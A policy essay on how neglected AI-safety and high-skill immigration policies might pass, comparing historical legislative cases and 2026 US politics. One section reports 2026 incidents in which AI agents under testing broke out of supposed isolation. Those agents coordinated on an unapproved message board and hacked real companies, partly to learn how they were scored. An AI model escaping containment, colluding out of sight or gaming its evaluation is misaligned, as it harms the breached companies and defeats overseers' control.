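Admitting more AI researchers is a form of high-skill immigration, and some advocates also consider it an AI safety measure. It has no champion in either field.

The safety argument for high-skill immigration starts from the fear of losing an AI race with China. If more of the world's best researchers moved to the United States, American developers would have a larger lead. They and the government might then worry less about delays and spend more time making models safe.

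Each step is open to doubt. A larger lead over China would not stop American developers from racing each other, and China could respond by recruiting harder. Most of the new arrivals would probably work on making AI more capable, because most of the jobs are there, so the policy could lead to dangerous models sooner. Some researchers might pass secrets to other governments, a risk that a bill would have to address. A visa only for safety researchers would avoid some of these problems, but officials would have to decide which research counts as safety.

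Experts strongly support high-skill immigration in general. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, recommended doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to every foreign student who earns a doctorate in science or technology at an American university. But no major survey has asked AI safety experts whether visas for AI researchers would make AI safer.

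President Biden briefly championed the idea. In October 2023 he ordered agencies to make it easier for AI experts to come to the United States through existing routes, including the O-1 and J-1 visas. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office and later imposed a $100,000 H-1B fee, which moved policy in the opposite direction.

Neither set of advocates has made researcher visas a priority. Supporters of high-skill immigration want green cards for many kinds of workers, and they may see a special rule for one field as a distraction. AI safety groups have focused their advocacy on tests, audits and state laws, and their September letter to the Senate does not mention immigration. For a group trying to keep Republican allies, adding visas to an AI bill would create a second set of opponents.

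The companies most able to lobby for high-skill visa reform often have the least need for it. A leading AI researcher has a good chance of qualifying for an O-1, and even a $100,000 H-1B fee is small compared with what frontier developers pay their best people. Startups and young researchers without a famous paper need reform more, but they have little influence in Washington.

The politics of admitting foreign AI workers may also be getting harder. Mullick argues that fear of AI will weaken support for the H-1B, and this applies especially to a bill for AI workers, since its sponsor would be inviting foreigners to build the technology that many voters expect to take their jobs. A bill limited to safety researchers would be easier to defend, but it would help so few people that a politician might not think it worth the trouble.

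Researchers who want to stay permanently face the same green card limits as other skilled immigrants. In the meantime, the Commerce Department could adopt the Institute for Progress's J-1 waiver proposal and publish criteria for supporting AI researchers whose work serves the public interest. It could do this without an act of Congress, but it would need an official willing to defend the policy.

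## Can one determined legislator get such a policy passed?

In *This immigration policy is a winner. It just needs a champion*, Kustov argues that voters would reward whichever party offered a well-designed plan to attract the world's best researchers. He writes that the programs already exist and "all that's missing is a politician to promote them".

If the main obstacle is a lack of political credit, a legislator who doesn't need the credit, or who finds a new way to earn it, should be able to advance the policy. But if the obstacle is committed opponents or a deadlock between the parties, the same legislator would work just as hard and fail.

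### Airline deregulation in 1978

From 1938, the federal Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. By 1976 it had not let in a single new major airline. Economists agreed almost unanimously that this kind of regulation was inefficient, yet reform seemed highly unlikely (Derthick and Quirk, *The Politics of Deregulation*, 1985). In 1962 President Kennedy sent Congress a bill to increase competition in surface transportation, but it never left committee. For about 15 years, the economists' agreement had almost no political effect (Altshuler, *The politics of deregulation*).

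In 1974 Senator Edward Kennedy was about to chair a minor subcommittee on administrative procedure. He hired Stephen Breyer, a Harvard law professor, who offered him a choice between airline regulation and procedural reforms prompted by the Watergate scandal. Kennedy, who was considering a run for president, chose the airlines, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution.

Kennedy's 1975 hearings made the economists' argument easy to follow by comparing fares. An airline that flew only within California, and so was exempt from federal fare control, charged $18.75 for the 338 miles from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Federally regulated airlines charged $41.67 for the 399 miles from Boston to Washington. Kennedy's staff then checked whether factors such as weather and passenger numbers could explain the difference. Bailey reports in *Air Transportation Deregulation* that the airlines'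 own trade association could explain only about $6 of a gap that was $20 to $30 on most routes.

Kennedy's subcommittee had no authority over airline law. Howard Cannon, a Nevada Democrat, chaired the one that did, and he held his own hearings, presumably because he did not want Kennedy to upstage him. Cannon was neutral at first but gradually became a supporter. Kennedy may have lost some credit when a rival copied him, but the policy benefited because Cannon, unlike Kennedy, could advance a bill.

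Presidents Ford and Carter both backed reform. In 1977 Alfred Kahn, an economist Carter had chosen to chair the board, began loosening the rules without waiting for Congress. His board allowed more discount fares and proposed opening underused airports, such as Newark, to any airline. Congress deregulated air cargo first, because the cargo airlines wanted it and the passenger airlines stayed out of the argument. Carter signed that law in November 1977, and Federal Express's share price rose from $9.16 in October to $34.75 in December.

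The Senate passed Cannon's passenger bill 83 to 9 on April 19, 1978 (Voteview, *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 763*). Carter signed the final law on October 24 (Library of Congress, 2022).

Derthick and Quirk, quoted in Yale Journal on Regulation's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas*, write that powerful industries and organised labour "fought as hard as they could" against deregulation and lost. They give much of the credit to agreement among political elites. This counts against the theory that organised opponents always win. But the airlines were more divided than that account suggests. United, the largest, endorsed deregulation in 1975, and the pilots' union had no full-time lobbyists. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* adds that regulation no longer served the industry well, since airlines earned lower returns than manufacturers. Inflation had also made politicians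 eager for anything that might lower prices.

Kennedy risked little and gained an issue that every passenger could understand. His case shows how a politician can find a new way to earn credit more than it shows one acting without it. John Robson, who chaired the board under Ford, had a more unusual motive. He said he had few views on airlines when he took the job, but saw a rare chance to change something significant when the government had no money for new programs.

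### The Orphan Drug Act of 1983

Orphan drugs treat diseases so rare that companies don't expect to profit from selling the drugs. Kennedy tried to get government help for them as part of a larger bill, which failed in 1978 and again in 1979. In 1980 Representative Elizabeth Holtzman, a New York Democrat, introduced a separate bill after a patient and her doctor asked for help. Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who had recently become chair of the House health subcommittee, held a hearing on it. No drug company testified, and the bill did not pass.

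Maurice Klugman, a television producer with a rare cancer, noticed a short newspaper article about the hearing. He and his brother Jack, the star of the drama *Quincy, M.E.*, made an episode about orphan drugs. Thousands of viewers wrote in, according to 99% Invisible's *Orphan Drugs*, and the next hearing, in March 1981, was standing room only. This time the drug industry testified, opposing a special law and arguing that the government should approve all drugs faster.

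Holtzman had left Congress by then, but later that year Waxman introduced his own bill, which offered companies tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs they could not patent. *Orphans in the Market* (Mikami, 2017) attributes the end of the industry's resistance to a rivalry within it. Makers of generic drugs saw a chance for good publicity and set up an institute for orphan drugs. The brand-name companies, which were fighting the generic makers over patents, endorsed Waxman's bill because they did not want to lose a public relations contest.

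The bill passed the House and then stalled in the Senate. Abbey Meyers, a leader of the patients' campaign, heard that one senator was secretly blocking it. The Klugmans made a second episode, about a senator who secretly blocks a bill, and the real senator soon gave way. Meyers thinks the law would not exist without that episode. She was closely involved, but the senator's identity is only a rumor, so nobody can check why he changed his mind. The generic makers' role is better documented.

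Waxman cut the tax credit to half the cost of clinical trials and dropped a plan to approve some drugs with less testing beforehand and more monitoring afterwards. President Reagan signed the law in January 1983. Regulators had approved 10 drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the law, but by 2010 they had approved more than 350. Some of these drugs are extremely expensive, partly because the law protects their makers from competition.

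Waxman's bill gave the drug companies money and asked little in return, so he did not have to defeat them. A sponsor of mandatory AI testing could not easily offer AI companies a similar deal, but a sponsor of tax credits for safety research might.

### The Nunn-Lugar program of 1991

In the fall of 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up and had thousands of nuclear weapons to dismantle. Senator Sam Nunn of Georgia and Representative Les Aspin of Wisconsin, the Democrats who chaired the two Armed Services committees, put $1 billion into the annual defense bill for humanitarian aid and dismantling weapons. They had to withdraw the money on November 13, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*.

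Conservative Republicans attacked the plan first. Many Democrats then abandoned it because Harris Wofford had just won an upset in Pennsylvania's Senate race by campaigning on domestic needs. President George H. W. Bush would say only that he had "no objection". Nunn angrily called his colleagues shortsighted. He was one of the most powerful members of Congress on military matters, and he cared about the policy even though it would win him few votes, but he still lost.

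Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican. They asked for less money and presented the plan as national security instead of foreign aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. They also had a new Harvard study estimating that the Soviets would need seven years to dismantle the weapons without American technical help. On November 25 the Senate approved their amendment 86 to 8, as Voteview's *Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274* records. The final law let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its existing budget.

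Only 12 days separated the defeat from the victory, and Nunn was just as determined the first time, so something else made the difference. He changed too many things at once for anyone to say which mattered most. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* finds that research funded by private foundations helped convince the senators that the matter was urgent, but it leaves open how much that research shaped the details of the law.

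The new description helped because most of Nunn's opponents were afraid of seeming to neglect voters at home and had no strong objection to dismantling Soviet weapons. People who want less immigration would be harder to win over this way, but the approach has worked on a small scale. Kustov points out that a 1992 law gave hundreds of Soviet weapons scientists a route to permanent residence and passed easily because nobody thought of it as an immigration bill.

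Whittlestone recommends something similar for AI in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. She suggests proposals that reduce AI risks and also serve goals governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks on power or water systems, and she insists that the other benefit be genuine. The sponsor of such a proposal could earn credit for the familiar goal, but would find it harder to include any safety rule that did not serve it.

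### The carbon tax

A carbon tax charges for fossil fuels according to how much carbon dioxide they release. In January 2019, 27 Nobel laureates in economics and all four living former chairs of the Federal Reserve published a statement calling for a carbon tax that would rise every year. The government would return all the money to citizens in equal payments. More than 3,500 economists eventually signed the statement.

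A week later Ted Deutch, a Florida Democrat, introduced a similar bill in the House. The tax would have started at $15 a ton and risen by $10 a year. The bill had more than 80 cosponsors, but only one, Francis Rooney of Florida, was a Republican. No committee voted on it.

Three Republicans who backed a carbon tax left Congress soon afterward. Bob Inglis of South Carolina introduced a carbon tax bill in 2009 and lost his primary the next year by more than two to one. In July 2018 the House voted 229 to 180 for a resolution calling such a tax harmful to the economy. Carlos Curbelo of Florida introduced a carbon tax bill four days later and lost his seat that November. Francis Rooney of Florida, who also backed a carbon tax, announced his retirement in 2019.

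The tax may not have ended any of these careers. Inglis had angered conservatives on other issues, Curbelo's district leaned Democratic, and Rooney had just said he was open to impeaching President Trump. But a Republican thinking of sponsoring the next bill could easily conclude that it had. Deutch left Congress in 2022, the year Democrats passed a climate law built mainly on subsidies.

Airline reform promised to lower fares, a price voters could see, while a carbon tax would raise several such prices. The payments to citizens would offset the increases for many households, but voters would have to trust the government to keep sending them. A sponsor can't win that trust just by holding good hearings.

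Noll (1996), in *The economics and politics of the slowdown in regulatory reform*, argues that economists' advice to scrap regulation has fared better than their advice to redesign it. One reason is that politicians use the design of an agency or procedure to help their allies and hurt their opponents. If so, airline deregulation is a weak precedent for AI testing rules, which would require new procedures and officials to run them.

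### California's two attempts at an AI safety law

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, also failed and then succeeded on the same issue. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down (Edwards, 2025, *California's newly signed AI law*). It made some prominent Democrats nervous, including Nancy Pelosi, but the legislature passed it in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected, among other things, that it did not cover smaller developers, CIO Dive reports.

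In his veto message, Newsom also announced the expert group that Fei-Fei Li later helped lead. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* describes how the group's report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Wiener made a second veto much harder to justify by following advice that the governor had requested.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". The state senate had passed it 37 to 0 before Wiener added the main disclosure rules, so the vote is weak evidence of support for them. Some large technology companies spent millions on a late campaign against the bill, according to Government Technology's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor.

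California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. The law protects whistleblowers and calls for a public computing cluster, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*.

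To get the law passed, Wiener gave up mandatory testing, the shutdown requirement and the special liability rules. The companies must describe their precautions publicly, but the state cannot block a model's release on the grounds that those precautions are weak.

### New York's RAISE Act

In New York, Assembly Member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the RAISE Act through the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul waited until almost the end of the year. City & State (2025) reports that she then proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a near copy of California's law.

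New York governors often agree to sign a bill only if lawmakers promise to amend it. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act if its sponsors refused her text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The sponsors accepted California's law as the base and won back several stronger terms. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026. Developers' duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Polk's *Governor Hochul signs final version* (2026).

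The table draws on IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

| | California's SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first passed | RAISE Act, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Safety plan | Published | Published before a model's release | Published, but not necessarily before release |
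| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| New oversight office | No | No | Yes, paid for by developers |

The sponsors accepted a 90% cut in the maximum fines. The final law also omits the outside audit requirement and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts.

The New York Law Journal (2025) judged that the law goes no further in substance than California's. That seems a little harsh. The new office can write regulations, so it could tighten the rules later without another fight in the legislature, and a report of a serious incident within three days is much more useful than one within fifteen.

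Technology lobbyists had argued that state laws should match so that companies would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). This argument weakened Bores's bill, but it also made it harder for the industry to argue against having a law. Wiener's success in California therefore probably helped Bores, who later lost his 2026 race for Congress.

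Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in both states. The two laws show that a determined sponsor can get something passed despite wealthy opponents, but they are little evidence of what a sponsor can do about a deadlock between parties. In Congress, a sponsor would also need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

### Determined sponsors who lost

The successful sponsors had advantages besides determination. Waxman and Nunn already chaired the relevant committees, and Kennedy needed the help of Cannon, who also chaired one. Nearly all of the sponsors settled for less than they first wanted. Their opponents were either divided, as the airlines were, or able to accept the smaller bill. None of the sponsors had to get a bill past two parties that each insisted on a version the other rejected.

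These are also famous successes, and it is easy to call a sponsor determined after the bill has passed. High-skill immigration has had determined sponsors who failed. Mike Lee tried for years to pass the Fairness for High-Skilled Immigrants Act without success, and Grassley and Durbin's H-1B bill is still not law. Someone who studied only these failures might conclude that champions make no difference.

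A fairer test would start with a list of policies that had documented expert support, drawn up before anyone knew which would pass. Researchers would record how much time and bargaining power each sponsor used early on, then check whether the policies whose sponsors used more became law more often. Even this test would probably overstate how much champions matter, because sensible politicians put their effort into bills that already have a chance.

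Researchers could reduce that problem by studying bills that lost their main sponsor for an unrelated reason, such as death or illness. If those bills did much worse than similar ones whose sponsors stayed, the sponsors probably mattered. Holtzman's departure did not stop the orphan drug bill, because Waxman was ready to take over. Durbin's retirement will add two more examples, his H-1B bill and his AI liability bill, but a convincing answer would need dozens of cases.

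## Does public attention help or hurt?

Some sponsors succeeded by getting attention. Kennedy used air fare comparisons that any passenger could understand, and the Klugmans put rare diseases on prime-time television. But Congress gave Soviet weapons scientists a route to permanent residence partly because so few people noticed. Advocates of neglected policies therefore disagree about whether to seek attention or avoid it.

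### The case for attention

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon made the best-known case that public attention helps. Drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington in the late 1970s, he described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials notice some problems and ignore others. Specialists develop solutions, often for years, whether or not anyone in power wants them. Elections and changes in the national mood alter what politicians are willing to do.

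A "policy window" opens when a disaster or an election makes politicians want a solution. Advocates then have a short time to offer theirs before interest fades. Congress can rarely write a good law from scratch that quickly, so the window mostly benefits advocates who already have a draft.

Public attention can also temporarily give a bill's sponsors credit they usually don't get, and it makes opponents who could have blocked the bill in committee explain their opposition.

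### The case for keeping quiet

Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued nearly the opposite in their 2021 essay *The Rise and Importance of Secret Congress*. They pointed out that Congress still passes many bipartisan laws, mostly on subjects that get little news coverage. In December 2020, for example, Congress banned most surprise medical bills and passed a major energy law inside a 5,593-page spending bill. Once a bill becomes well known, voters learn which party is for it, and members of the other party find it harder to support.

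Research by Frances Lee, who wrote *Insecure Majorities*, supports part of this argument. She studied Senate votes from 1981 to 2004 and found that the parties disagreed more about items on the president's agenda than about other items. This was true even of subjects like science and technology, which have no obvious liberal or conservative position. The reason may be that presidents choose more divisive items, though that explanation is less convincing for the technical ones.

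Leicht argues that passing a measure quietly works only when it carries little political risk, because otherwise a party can gain an advantage by publicizing it. Grants for AI safety research might pass this way, but mandatory testing probably could not, because the companies that oppose it can afford to publicize it themselves.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. When voters ignored the subject, company managers usually got the rules they wanted, because legislators relied on their expertise and let them help write the details. Managers lost much of this advantage on subjects that angered voters, such as executive pay.

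If Culpepper is right, low attention favors whichever side has the better lobbyists. That could help supporters of more green cards, since employers are on their side. It would hurt supporters of strict AI rules, because frontier developers know far more about their models than legislators do.

### Thalidomide, cyberattacks and COVID-19

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began investigating drug prices in 1959. His bill would have made companies prove that their drugs worked and, after three years, license their patents to competitors. In June 1962 members of the Senate Judiciary Committee, with help from the industry and the Kennedy administration, cut much of the bill.

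On July 15 *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market. Thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, mostly in Europe. The company that wanted to sell it in the US had already given samples to more than 1,000 doctors. The Senate passed a stronger version of Kefauver's bill 78 to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

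The 1962 law had little to do with the disaster. Kelsey had blocked thalidomide under a 1938 law that already required drugs to be safe. The new law mainly required companies to prove that their drugs worked, which Kefauver had wanted when almost no Americans had heard of thalidomide. Congress still left out his patent proposal, which would have cost the industry the most.

Cybersecurity legislation took longer. In 2012 a Senate bill on security standards for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines, twice fell short of 60 votes after the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it. In March 2020 a commission created by Congress recommended a narrower law that would make companies report serious attacks. Nine months later a security company revealed that Russian hackers had used software from SolarWinds to enter at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security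 company had no general legal duty to tell the government. In May 2021 criminals shut down the Colonial Pipeline, causing fuel shortages on the East Coast.

Members of both parties introduced bills that year to require reporting of cyberattacks, but negotiators dropped the requirement from the annual defense bill in December. The Senate passed a version by unanimous consent on March 1, 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine made more cyberattacks seem likely. It became law two weeks later as part of a spending bill. The law requires companies that run critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only after a federal agency has written the detailed rules, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for doing so.

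Both theories fit this case. Voters and legislators paid attention to the attacks, which made doing nothing look irresponsible. But hardly anyone outside the industry paid attention to the bill, so neither party had much reason to fight over it.

COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, which should have created the best opportunity in decades to prepare for the next pandemic, but Congress provided very little of the money the Biden administration sought. In September 2021 the administration published a $65 billion plan for faster vaccines, better tests and stronger monitoring, and it later asked Congress for $82 billion over five years. In December 2022 Congress did reorganise some of the government's preparedness work and create a White House office to coordinate it, but it left out a proposed bipartisan commission to investigate what had gone wrong.

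| Disaster | Was a draft ready? | Whom could people blame? | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Yes, Kefauver's bill | Drug companies | Passed a law in under three months |
| SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline | A proposal in 2020, bills by 2021 | Foreign hackers, and companies that kept attacks secret | Passed a law 15 months after the first attack became public |
| COVID-19 | Yes, a plan with a budget | Trump, China or public health officials, depending on party | Reorganised agencies but did not provide most of the money |

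Advocates had a usable proposal in all three cases, so the third did not fail for lack of one. Partisan disagreement over blame is a more likely explanation. Republicans and Democrats could both be angry at a drug company or a Russian hacker, but by 2022 politicians' opinions of the government's pandemic response largely followed party lines.

The cost to government could explain the difference just as well. The drug and cyber laws mostly imposed requirements on private companies, while pandemic preparedness needed tens of billions of dollars of public money. With only three cases, all of them famous, we can't separate these explanations.

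### H-1B visas: attention without a disaster

The December 2024 argument over H-1B visas began with green cards. After Trump named the investor Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI, the activist Laura Loomer attacked Krishnan for an earlier post that supported removing the country limits on green cards. Musk, Bannon and many others joined in, and the argument soon shifted to the H-1B. Nine months later, Trump imposed the $100,000 H-1B fee.

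No crisis had made Americans want more skilled immigrants, and supporters had no bill close to passing. Opponents, however, could appeal to voters who already cared about immigration. The public attention led many of those voters to think about a program they had rarely considered.

Public support for the program hardly changed. The attention seems to have worked by changing which voters Republican politicians worried about. This is bad news for advocates who hope publicity will mobilize the majority who favor high-skill immigration, because publicity also reaches opponents.

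But the online argument may not have caused the fee. Trump had already suspended the entry of many new H-1B workers in June 2020, during the pandemic, so he might have restricted the program again anyway.

### How much voters care about AI

According to Leicht, AI safety did well in early 2025 when pollsters asked people whether they supported it, but was "nowhere to be seen" when they asked people to rank their priorities. AI got much more attention in 2026, but how much voters seemed to care about it depended heavily on what pollsters asked.

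*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two polls from the last weeks of the campaign. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, and *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) describes an exit poll.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | AI or data centers: under 0.5%, tied for 19th |
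| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the country | AI: 3% |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote | AI: 1%, last on the list |
| CBS News exit poll | How much data centers mattered to your vote | A major factor for over half |

These results are compatible because a voter can call data centers a major factor, along with prices, health care and immigration, but can name only one issue as the most important. For a politician deciding how to spend limited time, the low numbers for AI as the most important issue are probably the better guide to how many votes it could change by itself.

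Even 1% can matter in a close race if those people all vote the same way, and campaigns acted as if it might. Hashim and colleagues report that technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. According to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran ads against technology companies or data centers.

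Most of that attention reflected voters' worries about electricity bills, water, jobs and large buildings near their homes, rather than AI safety. One ad in Montana featured the researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but it was unusual.

### The break-ins of 2026

The clearest test of whether a frightening event can help AI safety legislation began in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. The independent evaluator METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how OpenAI scored the test.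 OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. By September 9, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

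Under Kingdon's theory, conditions were good for AI safety legislation. Obernolte and Trahan had already published a draft in early June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). People could also blame specific companies, and neither party had a reason to defend them.

The harm from these incidents was much harder to picture than the harm from thalidomide, though. Nobody died, and few voters had heard of Hugging Face. Assigning blame was also awkward for some advocates of regulation, because Anthropic, the main corporate backer of the pro-safety network Public First, had to admit to break-ins of its own.

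### What Congress did in the following months

Congress was already working on AI before the break-in, so not everything that followed was a response to it. In late June the House Science Committee approved an Obernolte bill to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, had been in preparation since June.

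The break-in probably added urgency, judging by how Houchin and Subramanyam responded to it. McDaniel (2026) writes in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that by mid-September more lawmakers were willing to regulate AI development, but that progress might still be slow.

Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The day before, the House had passed a bill that would make state regulators consider a standard for charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need. A measure about electricity bills, which every voter sees, therefore reached the floor before one about catastrophic risk did.

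California acted faster by suing OpenAI in November over the break-in, alleging that better safeguards would have prevented it, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit needed no votes in Congress, but it can only address what one company has already done.

### The midterms

Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, flipping at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts. Voters also sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests.

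Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victory. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes part of it to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided few votes outside some local races. The polls support Hashim, and so does the size of the victory, since parties rarely win that many seats because of one new issue.

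Whatever caused the result, many Democrats have treated it as a reason to act on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader and has made AI regulation a key part of his campaign (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). His plan includes mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, liability for developers and a joint congressional committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

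That plan was a reply to a letter that Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had sent to both candidates. Hickenlooper (2026) complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly", asked for a plan that the new leader could start on the first day, and suggested a select committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, had proposed a bipartisan one in September, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026).

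This is the strongest sign so far that AI safety could become a priority for a party's leaders. A candidate for majority leader needs the votes of fellow senators, so Van Hollen presumably believes that many of them care about AI. But promises are easy to make in a leadership race. It would be a better sign if the winner gave a testing bill several days of Senate time.

Hickenlooper's letter also shows how attention could make the issue partisan. He argued that a select committee would help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That argument gives a Republican who might have supported the committee a reason not to.

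Voters are less divided. Most people who opposed a local data center voted for Democrats, but CBS News found that most Republicans opposed one too. In the discussion Mills reported, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said the places that restricted data centers differed little by party. Even a super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centers. So far, attention has made both parties more critical of the industry, though their agreement about data centers may not extend to testing rules.

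Public anger at an industry is not enough to get it regulated. *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes an article in which Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer points out that Congress never meaningfully regulated social media, despite years of debate after the 2016 election. Both parties attacked the platforms, but many Democrats wanted them to remove more posts and many Republicans wanted them to remove fewer. The parties don't have such opposite complaints about AI break-ins, which makes a law easier to write.

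Some critics of the quiet approach think Congress has already tried it on AI. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in private meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a serious mistake. The meetings led to a list of recommendations in 2024 but no major law. However, they are a poor test of the Secret Congress argument because the public knew about them, even though it could not follow the discussion. Famous executives attended, and reporters waited outside.

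### Was Leicht right about warning shots?

Leicht predicted that public attention would do little for frontier AI safety. Shortly after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, he wrote in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that "neither warning shots nor movement-building will suffice". He urged both sides to reach an agreement before the subject became more popular.

He expected voters to care most about jobs and children. A labor union would then have no reason to support a law about catastrophic risk when it could support one about layoffs. Safety advocates might add their own clause to a popular bill, but it would be the easiest part to remove because few voters would miss it. A super PAC that could not defeat the whole bill could still get that clause cut.

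Some of this has held up well. The data center bill reached the House floor before the FRONTIER Act, and Cruz put child safety ahead of other AI work. Voters' anger in November was mostly about data centers. Nearly five months after the break-in, Congress still had not passed a law on frontier AI.

The break-ins made frontier safety itself more prominent, so Leicht was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, when he saw no obvious way for that to happen. Senators seeking or choosing a new leader now talk about mandatory evaluations, and Hickenlooper wants to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Few members of Congress had gone that far a year earlier.

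It is too early to judge the whole prediction. The thalidomide law took less than three months, but the cyber law took 15, and at that pace a response to the July break-in would come in October 2027. Leicht also warned in his earlier essay that AI might seem safe until a catastrophic first accident. The 2026 incidents were more useful as warnings, since they frightened people without killing anyone.

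### What the 2027 Congress could show

Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the defeat could make him distrust the advisers who opposed regulation and because AI companies want to avoid angering Congress.

Other outcomes would support other views.

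| What happens in 2027 | Which view it supports |
|---|---|
| Mandatory testing becomes law with many Republican votes | Attention creates useful pressure |
| CAISI funding and research grants pass quietly while testing stalls | The quiet route works, but only for cheap measures |
| Laws on data centers and children pass after negotiators cut the clauses on frontier models | Leicht's view that attention helps other AI issues |
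| Democrats unite behind testing, and Republicans block it or Trump vetoes it | Attention makes a measure partisan |

The Democratic victory complicates this test. If a testing bill passes in 2027, the new majority could be the reason, and the break-ins might have mattered little. Republican votes would help distinguish these explanations. If Republicans who ignored the FRONTIER Act in 2026 support a similar bill in 2027, even though Democrats would get much of the credit, pressure from voters or fear of another incident would be a more likely explanation than party control.

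It would also help to know when members sign on to a bill. If those who had stayed out of the debate do so in the weeks after a new incident, and few do so in quiet months, attention is probably influencing them. Researchers should also check whether AI bills that the public never hears about pass at least as often as famous ones. If they do, publicity probably wasn't helping much.

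## Does the policy do better alone or as part of a larger deal?

Many laws that pass quietly are parts of bigger bills. The ban on surprise medical bills and the cyberattack reporting law both passed inside spending bills. Sponsors who want to pass a neglected policy have three main routes:

- A standalone bill covers one subject and needs its own time on the floor.
- A trade combines measures that different groups want, so that each group accepts something it dislikes.
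- A rider is a measure attached to a must-pass bill, which most members will vote for whatever they think of the rider.

Sponsors can combine these, for example by agreeing on a trade and then attaching it to a spending bill. Joining a larger bill improves a measure's chances only if:

**chance the larger bill passes × chance the measure stays in it > chance the measure passes alone**

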